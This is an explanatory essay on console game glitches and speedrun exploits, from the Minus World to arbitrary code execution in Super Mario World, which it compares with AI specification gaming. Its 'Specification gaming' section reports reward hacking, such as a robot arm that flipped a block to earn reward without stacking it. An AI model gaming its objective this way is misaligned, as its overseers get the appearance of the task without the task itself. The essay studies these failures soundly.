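# What video game exploits show about unanticipated behavior in programmed and learned systems

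## How a fully written program can surprise its makers

Video games for the home consoles of the 1980s and 1990s were small programs that stayed the same after they went on sale. Programmers wrote every rule in them, yet players have spent some forty years finding behavior that the programmers never intended. Characters slip through solid walls, and in a few games a player can enter and run a new program from inside the old one, which is called arbitrary code execution. A glitch is any unintended behavior, and an exploit is the deliberate use of a glitch or loophole to gain something. Many glitch hunters are speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time.

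Researchers who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems run into a problem that looks similar, in which a system satisfies the task as written without doing what they wanted. Games offer a long public record of unintended behavior in programs whose rules are completely fixed, so it is reasonable to ask whether that record could help people predict AI failures.

### Games as state machines

The simplest exact description of a game is a state machine. The state is all the values the program holds in memory at a given moment, such as where the character stands, how fast it is moving and which enemies are still alive. The program computes the next state from the current state and the buttons pressed. In *x Plays Pokémon, for Almost-Every x*, Hedges (2025) treats a game as a graph in which every state is a point, and from each point every button has an arrow to exactly one next state.

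A frame is one cycle of reading the input, updating the state and drawing the screen. The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), the console that ran the first *Super Mario Bros.* in 1985, runs about 60 frames a second. Murphy (2013) explains in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* that the NES has 2,048 bytes of general working memory and a controller with eight buttons. A game can read the controller only once per frame, and the state of eight buttons fits in one byte, so a complete record of what a player did takes up about 60 bytes per second. The process is deterministic, meaning that the game unfolds in exactly the same way every time that record is played back in an emulator, a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer.

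Luck on these machines is mostly arithmetic. The program keeps a number in memory, scrambles it by a fixed formula, and uses the result to decide, say, whether a wild creature attacks. Hedges counts that number as part of the state, like any other. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the player's button presses influence the random numbers on Nintendo's handheld Game Boy, so a player who acts identically twice gets the same luck both times. Speedrunners regularly use this.

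The definition needs some care about what belongs to a game's state and where a game begins, though these complications don't change the basic step. The older Atari 2600 had 128 bytes of memory, and *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) concludes that for one-player games those bytes are the whole state if the player uses a joystick. With a paddle controller, the state also includes the paddle's physical position. A real NES starts up with whatever values its memory happens to contain, as Murphy points out, while emulators tend to fill in a fixed pattern.

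A program can surprise the people who wrote all its rules, largely because it has so many possible states and inputs. Memory of 2,048 bytes holds 16,384 bits, which can form 2^16,384 different patterns, a number almost five thousand digits long. Most of those patterns never come up in play, but nobody has a list of the ones that do. Eight buttons allow 256 combinations in each frame, so at 60 frames per second there are 256^60 possible input sequences in a single second, or more than 10^144. Programmers write rules for the situations they imagine, and test those and some others, but the rules produce a next state for every combination of memory pattern and input.

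### Two correct rules and a locked gate

An invented example makes the problem small enough to check by hand. A corridor has ten squares, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right, with a locked gate on square 5. The character starts on square 1 and needs a key to get past the gate. The program contains two rules:

- Walking: the character moves one square in the direction the player presses, unless the locked gate is on that square.
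- Injury: a character who touches an enemy flies two squares backward, opposite to the direction it is facing.

Both rules look right and pass the obvious tests. Nobody can walk through the gate, and a character who runs into an enemy while heading right lands two squares back, on floor it has already crossed. But if the character walks to square 4, turns around, and is hit by an enemy coming from the left, it is knocked two squares to the right, because it is facing left. It lands on square 6, past the gate, without a key.

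The designer meant the gate to stop everyone who had no key, but wrote only one rule about walking and another about injury, with none about the gate itself. The designer never considered what the program would do when the character stood on square 4, facing left, with an enemy touching it. The program did not malfunction in that state. The designer had wrongly assumed that the space behind a character is always space the character has walked through, and that assumption appears nowhere in the program.

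The corridor has at most 80 states (ten positions, two directions to face, enemy touching or not, key or no key), so a tester could check them all in an afternoon. Checking every state quickly becomes impractical as a program grows.

Real glitches can have the same structure. In *Super Mario Bros.* the player can sometimes make Mario jump a second time off the side of a wall. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) traces this to two reasonable procedures that overlap. The game moves Mario first and pushes him back out of any wall afterward. It also lets him jump whenever there is a block directly beneath him. For a moment he is slightly inside the wall with a brick under his foot, which the game counts as ground. This diagnosis is a convincing expert inference from the game's behavior, as Forward and colleagues did not inspect its code.

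### Implicit and explicit rules

Unlike a game's makers, players don't normally see the code, so they guess the rules from what the game looks like. In *A Practiced Practice* (2014), the games scholar Scully-Blaker proposed the term "implicit rules" for those that players take for granted because the game's world seems to be a coherent place, and "explicit rules" for those that actually govern what happens.

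In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998), for example, a player naturally assumes that the hero, Link, cannot pass through a closed door. The explicit rule is that he usually cannot, but at one particular door a well-timed hop carries him slightly into the wall, and from there he can get through and skip the first three dungeons. On this view, a runner who uses the trick is not cheating, because explicit rules "cannot be broken" and anything the program allows is within them. Scully-Blaker (2018), in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, later equated explicit rules with the code as it actually applies, and added that speedrunners often know a game's world more thoroughly than the people who built it.

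The word "explicit" is a little misleading, because presumably no programmer at Nintendo wrote a rule permitting that hop. The hop follows from other rules, roughly as a theorem follows from axioms. Somebody had to discover it, which is why having every rule in writing is weak protection against surprise.

Scully-Blaker also mentions a case that does not fit the distinction neatly. In *Pokémon Yellow* (1998), runners corrupt the game's memory so that the hero, with no Pokémon and 0:00 on the clock, leaves his house and arrives at the Hall of Fame, where the game records its winners. Scully-Blaker suggests that if players can rewrite the game's memory, then perhaps even the code is only an implicit rule. The case fits the state-machine description more easily, because the console still computes each state from the one before. The programmers were wrong about which parts of memory a player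 could affect.

Ricksand made a more serious criticism in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* (2021). If implicit rules are whatever the average player assumes, we need to know who the average player is. *Ocarina of Time* has a dungeon full of false walls that Link must walk through, so even someone playing as the designers wished could not safely assume that solid-looking things are solid. And if anything the code allows is fair, cheat codes are fair too, yet speedrunners reject them. Ricksand prefers a distinction borrowed from a YouTube commentator, in which a glitch is an unintended mechanic with an unintended result, while an exploit is an intended mechanic with an unintended result. This is narrower than the usual sense of "exploit". Letting Link die on purpose so that he comes back to life closer to the next goal is an exploit in this sense, because death itself works as the designers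 intended.

These objections matter for writing a competition rulebook. But Scully-Blaker's distinction still works fairly well for understanding surprises, because it requires only a difference between what people believe about a program and what is true of it.

### Speedruns and their categories

A speedrun lasts from the first button press a game requires to the last. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) reports that speedrun.com, the largest site for speedruns, hosts more than 5.4 million runs and has 2.4 million registered users. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) defines the categories in which runs compete. In an any% ("any percent") run, the player gets from a fixed start to a fixed end by any means the general rules allow; these rules ban modified hardware, for example. A 100% run must complete every objective, and a glitchless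 run may not use glitches.

Allowing glitches saves much more time in some games than in others. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the any% record in November 2026 was 4 minutes 54.299 seconds, about eight seconds faster than the glitchless record of 5 minutes 2.685 seconds. The designers of *Super Mario 64* (1996) expected players to collect at least 70 stars before the final fight. Collecting them takes an hour or more, but by April 2023 the record for finishing with no stars was 6 minutes 20 seconds.

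Speedrunners of *Ocarina of Time* admit in their rules for the glitchless category that they find it hard to define a glitch, so they vote on techniques and publish a list of those permitted and banned. Ricksand finds this arbitrary and proposes allowing any technique that does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Groß and colleagues reply that what is true in a fiction depends partly on its audience, so this principle does not remove the arbitrariness. Speedrunning communities know their games about as well as anyone, yet when they tried to define "play it as intended", they ended up voting on individual cases.

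### Tool-assisted runs

A tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, is a file of button presses that an emulator feeds to a game, so the run doesn't depend on human reflexes. TASVideos, a website that judges and publishes such runs, compares the file to the paper roll of a player piano. The author moves the game forward one frame at a time, saving the state so they can go back after a mistake. Authors also watch values in the game's memory, including those used to generate its random numbers, and so learn how to get the random outcomes they want.

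A tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) is stored as a file of inputs, which works only if the game is deterministic, so that the same button presses always lead to the same result. Playing back the file takes no dexterity, so the run also sets an upper limit for human players. Cook and colleagues observe that nobody can really beat the best TAS by hand, because the winning inputs would become the new best TAS. They also stress that people build these runs manually, without AI search.

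TASVideos argues, much as Scully-Blaker does, that a tool-assisted run isn't cheating. No designer planned for a player who presses a button 30 times a second, but the game accepts the presses, so the run violates only design habits that grew up around human limits. Those habits did give some protection, though, because weaknesses that no human could reach by hand were harmless until players used tools to enter the inputs.

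### How glitch hunters work

Pressing buttons at random is a poor way to explore a game. In October 2021 a channel on the streaming site Twitch began feeding the digits of π to *Pokémon Sapphire* as button presses, one per second. When Hedges wrote about it, the channel had made over 100 million presses and the character had never left the starting area. Hedges proves that the digits of almost every real number would eventually win any deterministic game in which a player cannot get permanently stuck. But the guaranteed waiting time is so long that, in practice, the theorem does not help anyone find a behavior they know the game contains.

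Glitch hunters search more cleverly than that. Forward and colleagues describe three approaches, one of which is reverse engineering, or taking the finished program apart to see how it works. In *Your glitch discoveries*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, one contributor reports having worked out the mechanics of a glitch in *Dragon Warrior III* by disassembly, which turns machine code back into readable instructions.

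Another approach is to take an isolated report of an event and try to reproduce it, which is not always possible. A speedrunner once completed a level of *Super Mario 64* with the help of a glitch that, according to the prevailing theory, happened when a cosmic ray flipped a single bit in the console's memory. If the theory is correct, no input caused the change, and there may be no sequence of button presses that repeats it.

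The last approach is to repeat the same action many times in case something breaks. Players of *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* (2002) suspected for years that they could get past a barrier early. Someone eventually did it by accident, but it took years more before anyone could do it again.

Cook and colleagues add that hunters try tricks that have worked in other games, since games often share code. This is a modest form of prediction from past cases. They also report that many discoveries are accidental and that a glitch can be known before anyone sees a use for it. Some tricks in *Super Mario Bros.* were thought possible only for a TAS until people found an easier method or got better.

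Glitch hunters mostly work without the tools of professional software testing. A security researcher would use a fuzzer, a program that bombards software with generated inputs and keeps the interesting results, but Forward and colleagues find that glitch hunters typically do not. In 2016, however, the glitch hunter sockfolder wrote a program to search through Mario's possible movements, and it found a practical method for a trick that had previously been done only in tool-assisted runs. Still, the catalog of known glitches largely reflects where enthusiasts chose to look, so a game with few known glitches may just have had few people looking for them.

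### Specification gaming

The AI counterpart is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, gives its standard definition, which is behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The specification is what the makers of a system tell it to do or reward it for, which may differ from what they want. A student who copies a classmate's homework to get the marks is gaming a specification in this sense.

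In their main example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn more reward. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Placing the red block on the blue one would have raised that face, but the arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which also raised it and was easier. The researchers had assumed that a high bottom face meant a lifted block, much as the designer of the corridor had assumed that the floor behind a character was safe.

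By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such cases. Some were caused by faults in the reward and others by faults in the simulated world. They trace many of the cases to unconscious assumptions, "details that simply never occurred to the designer". They also note that whether a behavior looks good or bad depends on one's goal. A clever loophole is evidence that a learning algorithm works to a researcher testing it, but a failure to someone who needs the blocks stacked. Speedrunners and game designers could disagree about the Door of Time in much the same way.

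One of their warnings also has a close parallel in tool-assisted runs. A weak learning algorithm may miss an intricate loophole that a stronger one would find, and end up near the intended solution instead. A specification can therefore seem sound for years and then fail because the search for loopholes improved.

The likeness is real, but it does not by itself make past exploits useful for prediction. They might show which kinds of mistake recur from one program to the next, and their dates of discovery might show how long flaws stay hidden while capable people search for them. But each glitch may also be peculiar to its own game and teach nothing beyond it. The question is whether studying game exploits would have helped someone foresee the upside-down block, or would help them foresee the next case like it.

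## Super Mario Bros. and Super Mario 64: errors in movement and collision

Nintendo's programmers wrote *Super Mario Bros.* in about 8,000 lines of assembly language, in which each line is a single instruction to the processor. Enthusiasts have reconstructed the source code of *Super Mario 64*, which moved Mario into three dimensions eleven years later. Forward and colleagues put the reconstruction at more than 600,000 lines, mostly in the higher-level language C. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 22 hours to read the older program and about ten months of full-time work to read the newer one.

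How easily reading the code could have exposed a glitch before players found it depends on the glitch's source. Some of the best-known glitches come from a single identifiable line, while others come from routines that each look correct on their own.

### Walls that Mario can enter

The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* is possible because the game moves Mario before checking for walls, then pushes him out of any wall he has entered. Suppose the face of a wall is at position 160, and Mario's leading foot is at 158 and moving three pixels per frame. In the next frame the foot is at 161, one pixel inside the wall. If the foot had started at 157, it would have stopped at exactly 160, touching the wall without entering it. According to TASVideos, the game tracks positions in sixteenths of a pixel, which the screen cannot show, so two jumps that look identical can end differently. TASVideos lists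 "some luck" among the requirements for a wall jump. Because the machine is deterministic, that luck consists of these differences in position that the player cannot see.

A wall is a stack of blocks, each 16 pixels tall, and Mario can jump a second time from inside it only if his foot enters at the boundary between two blocks. The game then counts the lower block as ground. The programmer assumed that a character with a block under his foot is standing on it, which is true everywhere except inside a wall. Mario was never supposed to be inside a wall, but he often is, because the game moves him first and corrects his position afterward.

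Forward and colleagues class the wall jump as an error of order, because the glitch would disappear if the game corrected Mario's position before testing for ground. Neither routine contains a visible mistake on its own. To find the problem by reading the code, someone would have to consider both routines together and ask what the jump test does with a position that the game has not yet corrected. That is feasible with 8,000 lines, but few people would ask unless they already suspected something.

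The wall moonwalk is a real counterpart to the invented example of the corridor with the locked gate. The error comes from how the game decides which way to push Mario out of a wall. According to Forward and colleagues' reconstruction, it moves him backward, which works if he walked in facing forward. If the player turns Mario around just before he enters, the same push sends him through the wall and out the other side, which lets the player skip whole sections of a level.

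TASVideos gives a slightly different rule. While Mario is in the air, the game pushes him opposite to the direction the player is steering, so steering away from a wall moves him deeper into it. While he is standing, the direction depends on where his upper body is relative to the wall's left edge. This rule is probably the better guide because it separates cases that the other account treats as one. In both accounts, the direction of the push depends on something the player can change at the last moment.

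The moonwalk would have been easier than the wall jump to catch by reading the code, because the assumption behind it is in one routine. Anyone who saw that the direction of the push depended on steering could have asked what happens when the player steers the other way. Players change direction so often that some of those changes are bound to fall on a frame that triggers the error, even though a frame lasts only a sixtieth of a second.

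### A life counter that turns negative

In *Super Mario Bros.*, a player who has exactly 128 lives and loses one gets an immediate game over. *List of Super Mario Bros. glitches*, a page on the fan encyclopedia Super Mario Wiki, says the likely cause is a signed byte.

A byte has eight bits and therefore 256 possible patterns. A program can read these patterns as the numbers 0 to 255, or as signed numbers from −128 to 127, in which case every pattern that begins with a 1 stands for 256 less than its ordinary value. The pattern 01111111 is 127 either way. Adding one gives 10000000, which is 128 as an ordinary number but −128 as a signed one. If the game reads the number of lives as signed and ends when it is negative, a player with 128 lives meets that condition.

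That explains why 128 is a dangerous number, but not why losing a life at exactly 128 ends the game. Subtracting one from 10000000 gives 01111111, or 127, so a program that subtracted the lost life before checking the sign would let Mario continue. Either the game checks before it subtracts, or it stores a number slightly different from the player's count of lives, or the reports of exactly 128 are off by one or two. In each case, the fault is that the counter can't hold so many lives.

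The programmers presumably assumed that nobody would collect that many lives. Yet the game contains a trick that lets players earn extra lives indefinitely. In a 2010 interview for the game's 25th anniversary, its creator, Shigeru Miyamoto, confirmed that his team had included the trick on purpose. They tested it at length to decide how hard it should be. *The Super Mario Bros infinite 1-up* quotes him as saying that players turned out to be "a lot better" at keeping it going than the team had expected.

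Someone reading the code could have found the limit in minutes, since a test for negative numbers on a one-byte counter gives the wrong result above 127. The code contained no information about how patient players would be, and the team misjudged this even after extensive testing. Nintendo capped the count at 128 in the later remake for *Super Mario All-Stars*.

### The Minus World

Level 1-2 of *Super Mario Bros.* ends in a hidden room called a warp zone, where three pipes let Mario skip ahead to world 4, 3 or 2. A player who gets Mario through the wall next to this room can enter a pipe too early, which takes him to an underwater level labeled "World -1" on the screen. The pipe at the end of that level leads back to its beginning, so the level repeats until time runs out.

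In *the minus world explained v2.0*, doppelganger (2024) went through the disassembled code of *Super Mario Bros.* and found that the Minus World comes from how the game decides where the pipes lead. The wall glitch, which Nintendo blamed, only lets the player reach the pipes early.

The game keeps a small table with a row of three destinations for each of its three warp zones. It also uses these numbers to print the labels above the pipes. The game draws all text from a numbered set of small pictures called tiles. Tiles 0 to 9 are the numerals, the next 26 are the letters, and tile 36 is blank. One warp zone, at the end of level 4-2, has only a middle pipe, which leads to world 5. The programmers put 36 on either side of the 5 to leave those labels blank. The game would also treat 36 as a destination, but this did not matter in that room because it has no pipes under the blanks.

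The game chooses a row of the table using a single number in memory. As Mario approaches a warp zone like the one in 1-2, the game sets this number to 1, apparently just to mark the pipes there as warp pipes. Once the screen has scrolled all the way to the right, the game replaces the 1 with 4, 5 or 6, depending on the warp zone. When Mario enters a pipe, the game uses only the number's last two binary digits to pick the row.

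| Situation | Number in memory | In binary | Last two digits | Pipes lead to worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp zone at the end of 1-2 | 4 | 100 | 00 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Warp zone at the end of 4-2 | 5 | 101 | 01 | 36, 5, 36 |
| Secret warp zone in 4-2 | 6 | 110 | 10 | 8, 7, 6 |
| End of 1-2, before the screen has scrolled fully | 1 | 001 | 01 | 36, 5, 36 |

A leftover 1 therefore selects the row for 4-2, even though Mario is in a room with three real pipes. According to doppelganger's analysis, this is because the 1 that marks a warp pipe coincidentally ends in the same two binary digits as the 5 that identifies the 4-2 warp zone. This contradicts a popular answer on Retrocomputing Stack Exchange, which describes the 4-2 row as the default "for unknown reasons".

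World 36 does not exist, but the program never checks that. It looks for the world in a list with eight entries, reads a number from well past the end, and uses that number, 51, as a position in the list of levels. That list has 36 entries, so the program reads past its end too and gets a byte from the data about enemies. The byte happens to be 1, the code for an underwater level that the game uses as both 2-2 and 7-2.

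The endless loop has a similar cause. The level's data specify where the exit pipe leads, but each entry applies only in a particular world, and none applies in world 36, so the destination remains the level Mario is already in. The screen shows 36 as a blank tile, followed by the usual hyphen and a 1, which players read as minus one.

Nintendo also released the game on disk in Japan, and in that version the same mistake leads to different levels because the data are in a different order and the program reads different bytes. Super Mario Wiki's *Minus World* describes three levels. The first is an underwater version of 5-3 in which several princesses and a headless Bowser, the game's chief villain, float about. A copy of 7-3 comes next, followed by an underground version of 4-4. A player can finish all three, after which the game returns to the title screen as if the player had won. Someone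 who had noticed in 1985 that the program accepts impossible world numbers could have predicted that world 36 would be strange, but they would have had to look up the bytes that came next on the cartridge or disk to predict what was in it.

The programmers had assumed that Mario could not reach the pipes until the screen had scrolled all the way across, in which case the number in memory would always be correct by the time he took one. They included a test that seems meant to set the number to 1 only if Mario is near the top of the screen, where the intended route runs. But doppelganger found that the test has roughly an even chance of passing in any frame, so it almost always passes within a fraction of a second. If the number had stayed at zero, the pipes would only have taken Mario back to the surface.

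The code for ordinary pipes in *Super Mario Bros.* relies on the same assumption. TASVideos explains that the game stores a single destination for all the pipes and vines on the screen and updates it as the level scrolls. A player who gets Mario unusually far to one side of the screen can enter a pipe while the stored destination belongs to a different pipe. Speedrunners call this a wrong warp and use it to save time.

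doppelganger explained the Minus World completely by reading the code, but started from a known glitch and worked backward. To predict the glitch from the code, a reader would have had to connect the wall, the scrolling, the faulty test, the double use of one number and the blank labels. Even people who knew what they were looking for missed parts of it. TheTVDB's *New Discovery for Minus World in Super Mario Bros!* (2022), the listing for a video that analyzes the code, reports an odd instruction that keeps the warp zones from working as designed, probably the same faulty test. The missing check on the world number, however, was easy to spot. A reviewer could have objected to its absence without imagining how anyone would get to world 36, and adding the check would have prevented the Minus World.

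For the arcade version, Nintendo removed some of the bricks used to get through the wall, but players found other ways in. In the remakes, the pipes lead to the proper worlds. A recent compilation of challenges from the original game detects the wall trick and rewinds the player to a point before it.

Miyamoto seems not to have minded the Minus World much. In the 2010 interview he agreed that it was a bug, but he also called it "kind of a feature" because it doesn't crash the game. He was less relaxed in April 1986, when readers of a Japanese magazine were asking how to reach a rumored World 9. Famimaga's *World 9 Is Caused By Interference* (1986) paraphrases his explanation that only electrical interference could produce such a level, and that players should stop looking because they might break their consoles. He was right about World 9, which nobody can reach by normal play. But the program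 accepts 9 for the same reason it accepts 36, and players could reach world 36 using only a controller.

### Checks that go out of date

In *Super Mario 64*, Forward and colleagues found a time-of-check to time-of-use error, a type they did not see in the three older Mario games they studied. In this type of error, a program checks that a condition holds, does something else, and then acts as though the condition still held. Security specialists know of cases in which a program confirms that a user may write to a file, but an attacker swaps in a different file before the writing begins.

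The game's best-known example involves a yellow rabbit called MIPS, named after the console's processor architecture. Ukikipedia's *MIPS*, from a wiki about the game, explains that the rabbit appears in the castle basement once the player has 15 stars, and that Mario can catch and carry him. Mario takes up more room while holding the rabbit, so the game shifts Mario back slightly when he puts it down. The game checks that Mario is within bounds while he holds the rabbit, but not after the shift. If a closed door is right behind him, the shift can move him through it into a part of the castle that should stay locked until he has made more progress.

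The programmers assumed that a small adjustment to a legal position gives another legal position, but this fails when Mario is against a door. A careful reader of the code could find this kind of mistake fairly mechanically, by listing every line that changes Mario's position and checking whether a collision test follows. The search would be long in a program of this size, and most of the lines without a test would be harmless.

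The zero-second race depends on a longer delay. Koopa the Quick, a turtle who races Mario to a flagpole, starts the race when Mario comes near him, but if Mario is in the air, the race doesn't start until he lands. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario 64 glitches* describes the same delay with other characters, whose text boxes stay closed until Mario touches the ground. The delay is sensible because a conversation that interrupted a jump would be awkward. The programmers evidently assumed that a player who jumps near the turtle will also land there.

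But the level also contains cannons, and a player can fly from one to the next without landing. If Mario passes the turtle in the air and first touches the ground at the flagpole, the race starts and ends at the same moment, with a time of zero seconds. A reader of the code could see that the race might start long after the check, but would have to think of the cannons to realize that Mario could already be at the finish. If the game measured the distance between Mario and the turtle again when Mario landed, the shortcut would not work.

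### Parallel universes

Other glitches in *Super Mario 64* come from representing the same position in two number formats. The game stores Mario's coordinates as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation and can represent very large distances. But to find the floor below him or the ceiling above him, it converts each coordinate to a 16-bit whole number, which can only range from −32,768 to 32,767.

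The conversion drops the fraction and keeps the last 16 binary digits. Suppose Mario is 65,636 units from the center of the map. In binary, that is 1 00000000 01100100, which has 17 digits. Dropping the leading 1, which is worth 65,536, leaves 100. The game therefore checks for a floor at 100, and if there is one, Mario can stand on it even though his actual coordinate is 65,636. Coordinates of 131,172 and −65,436 also convert to 100. A coordinate of 40,000 fits into 16 digits, but it begins with a 1, so the result is negative, like the 128 lives. Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* gives the result as 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536.

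The floors of a level therefore seem to repeat every 65,536 units in all directions, and players call the copies parallel universes. The game stores only one set of floors, but it detects those same floors when Mario is far away. It uses the full coordinates for walls and objects, so a copy has floors and ceilings but no walls, enemies or coins, unless Mario brings something with him.

According to The pannenkoek2012 Wikia, the programmers did not anticipate that Mario would ever be so far from the center. Ordinary jumps and runs do not take him that far. *Super Mario 64 Source*, which documents the reconstructed code, lists a level boundary of 8,192 units, and the 16-bit numbers extend four times as far.

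Other glitches broke the assumption by giving Mario extremely high speeds. The game divides his movement in each frame into four quarter steps and cancels the movement if a step would end out of bounds. This should keep him inside the level, but the game checks only where each step ends. It therefore allows a quarter step of 65,536 units, which crosses empty space but ends over a copy of the floor. To take all four steps at this length, Mario has to travel 262,144 units in one frame, sixteen times the full width that the boundary allows.

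Forward and colleagues note that a runner would need about 12 hours to build up the momentum, so the technique doesn't save time in a normal run. It appeals mainly to players who try to finish the game with as few presses of the jump button as possible, because it avoids one press.

Height also causes errors, because the game uses the shortened number to find a floor or ceiling but the full number to respond to it. If Mario is at a height of 65,636 in a level with a ceiling at 500, the game shortens his height to 100 and finds that ceiling above him. It then compares the ceiling with his full height, treats him as having gone through it, and stops him from rising. At a height of −65,436, his shortened height is also 100, and the game may find a floor at, say, 0. Since his full height is below that floor, the game instantly lifts him more than 65,000 units onto it, which players call an overflow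 jump. TASVideos credits the discovery to Tyler Kehne, who came across it while testing ideas for a tool-assisted run that already used parallel universes.

The original console often crashes before Mario can do any of this. The Nintendo 64 cannot convert a floating-point number above about 2.1 billion (2^31) to a whole number. When Mario walks, the game calculates how far he should lean by multiplying his speed by 16,384 and converting the result. His walking speed therefore cannot reach 2^31 / 16,384 = 131,072 without a crash, and he needs twice that to cross between universes with four full steps. Nintendo's later Wii and Wii U releases do not crash this way, so some routes work only there. The original programmers could not have learned this from their 1996 code, because the difference comes from software that Nintendo wrote years later to imitate the console.

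The truncation is easy to see in the code. The documentation of the reconstructed source mentions parallel universes beside the function that finds ceilings, although whoever wrote that comment already knew about the glitch. A reviewer in 1996 could have noticed that a large number was being stored in too small a space and worked out in a minute that a coordinate of 65,636 becomes 100. The programmer could have answered that Mario never gets anywhere near 65,636. To prove the programmer wrong, the reviewer would have needed to find a way for Mario to move fast enough to get that far, which depended on other mistakes elsewhere in the 600,000 lines.

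## Super Mario World: from moving objects to running new code

In the Minus World and parallel universes, Mario is somewhere he should not be, but the console still runs only Nintendo's instructions. In *Super Mario World* (1990), for the Super Nintendo Entertainment System (SNES), players can make the console run instructions they composed themselves by moving ordinary objects around a level. They have used this to jump straight to the closing credits and to run *Pong* and *Snake* from an unmodified cartridge.

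### Numbers that act as instructions

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, each holding a number. Some of these numbers are data, such as Mario's position. Others are instructions. For example, 1 might mean "draw the screen". Nothing in a cell marks which kind of number it holds. The processor reads the number in one cell as an instruction, carries it out, and normally moves on to the next cell. If it reaches a cell that holds Mario's position, it carries out whichever instruction has that number.

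A pointer is a number that gives the location of something in memory. Programs use pointers to find data and the instructions to run next. Memory corruption happens when an operation changes data in the program's memory that it was never meant to change. This can be especially serious if the data is a pointer.

A made-up game with twelve memory cells shows why. It has four objects, numbered 0 to 3, and stores each object's position in the cell with the same number.

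| Cell | Number in it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Position of object 0 |
| 1 | 3 | Position of object 1 |
| 2 | 6 | Position of object 2 |
| 3 | 9 | Position of object 3 |
| 4 | 5 | Pointer to the cell where the program continues after moving an object |
| 5 | 1 | Instruction: draw the screen |
| 6 | 3 | Instruction: skip the next cell unless the player has reached the goal |
| 7 | 2 | Instruction: roll the credits |
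| 8 | 4 | Instruction: begin the next frame at cell 9 |
| 9 | 5 | Instruction: read the controller |
| 10 | 6 | Instruction: store the moving object's new position in the cell with its number |
| 11 | 7 | Instruction: continue at the cell that the pointer in cell 4 gives |

Each frame, the processor starts at cell 9, reads the controller and stores the new position of whichever object the player is moving. It then follows the pointer to cell 5, draws the screen, skips the credits and goes back to cell 9.

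Now suppose another glitch lets the player move object 4, which does not exist. The program never checks the object's number, so it stores the position in cell 4, just past the end of the table of positions. That cell holds the pointer. Moving object 4 to position 7 therefore sets the pointer to 7, and the processor goes straight to the credits.

The player could also move it to position 0. The processor would then go to cell 0 and treat the positions of objects 0 and 1 as instructions, in that order. If those objects were at positions 1 and 2, the processor would draw the screen and roll the credits. This is arbitrary code execution, because the player has written a short program by arranging objects.

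An SNES game keeps its instructions on the cartridge, in memory that players cannot change. One participant in a TASVideos discussion noted that the *Super Mario World* glitch gets around this by making the console read its working memory as though it were the cartridge.

### The jump to the credits

A player called anta discovered the fault behind the first published run and posted a recording with notes in Japanese. Others in the tool-assisted speedrunning community, chiefly p4plus2 and smallhacker, worked out what was happening, and Masterjun built a run that reached the credits in 2 minutes 36.40 seconds. *Pokémon Plays Twitch*, by Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter, describes it as the first run on TASVideos to reach a game's credits by arbitrary code execution.

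The fault closely resembles the invented one. Mario can ride a dinosaur called Yoshi, who picks up objects with his tongue and spits them out. When he does, the game stores the object's position in a table with room for twelve objects. Players found a way to make Yoshi spit out a nonexistent object whose number is far beyond the end of the table. The game still stores a position for it, but in the stack, an area of memory that includes pointers to where the processor should resume after finishing a task. Because the stored position depends on where Yoshi is standing, the player can choose where the resulting false pointer leads.

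The processor then executes other data as instructions. In Masterjun's run, this data included the screen positions the game stores for drawing some score numbers, a puff of smoke and pieces of Mario's cape. It also included random numbers. To get the right ones, Masterjun had to advance the game's random-number generator 1,197 times, mostly by letting fish flop on the floor.

In April 2013 Masterjun, in *Submission #3957*, reduced the time to 1 minute 39.74 seconds using a different fault. The game uses an object's number to find the routine for that kind of object. One glitch can create an object with an unused number. The game still looks up a routine for it, gets a meaningless pointer, and sends the processor to the table of screen positions.

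The Minus World comes from a similar missing check, but there the game only loads the wrong level. In *Super Mario World*, the console looks for instructions in the wrong place, which is far more serious. The two omissions would have looked about equally harmless to a reviewer. Presumably nobody at Nintendo worried about objects without a routine, because every object the designers placed in the game had one.

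Masterjun could not control enough of the table to write a whole program there, so the positions formed a single instruction to jump to the part of memory where the console records which buttons the players are pressing. The console then ran the button presses as instructions. Extra controllers helped because their buttons could supply more instructions in each frame. Another player, antaasas, had already used the same fault, but Masterjun reports that the earlier run relied on an emulator error and would not have worked on a real console.

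A third route appeared in May 2014. TASVideos describes it as a glitch in which Yoshi eats a Charging Chuck, an enemy normally immune to his tongue. It cut the time to about 42 seconds. Five years later, *Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019) used the same basic trick to reach 41.68 seconds, about three tenths of a second faster.

### Humans catch up

The A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes* credits Jeffw356 with first performing the jump by hand, on an emulator in 2014. Some doubt remained about whether it would work on the console itself until January 2015, when the speedrunner SethBling finished the game on an original SNES in 5 minutes 59.6 seconds, according to Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015).

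According to Kotaku Australia, people once considered the trick almost impossible for a human. By 2018 SethBling had finished the game in under 55 seconds, and a later run took about 45. In the 45-second run, he finished without completing a level. Forward and colleagues explain that he placed objects with pixel precision to form a pointer to the credits, then used a fault in how the game loads objects to make the processor follow it.

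Guinness World Records' *Super Mario World 0 exit completed in 41.022 seconds to break record* lists two faster runs from 2020. SethBling finished in 41.350 seconds in April, and a Brazilian player, FURiOUS, finished in 41.022 in June. FURiOUS's time is shorter than that of the best tool-assisted run, but the two aren't directly comparable because the clock for a tool-assisted run starts earlier, when the console is switched on.

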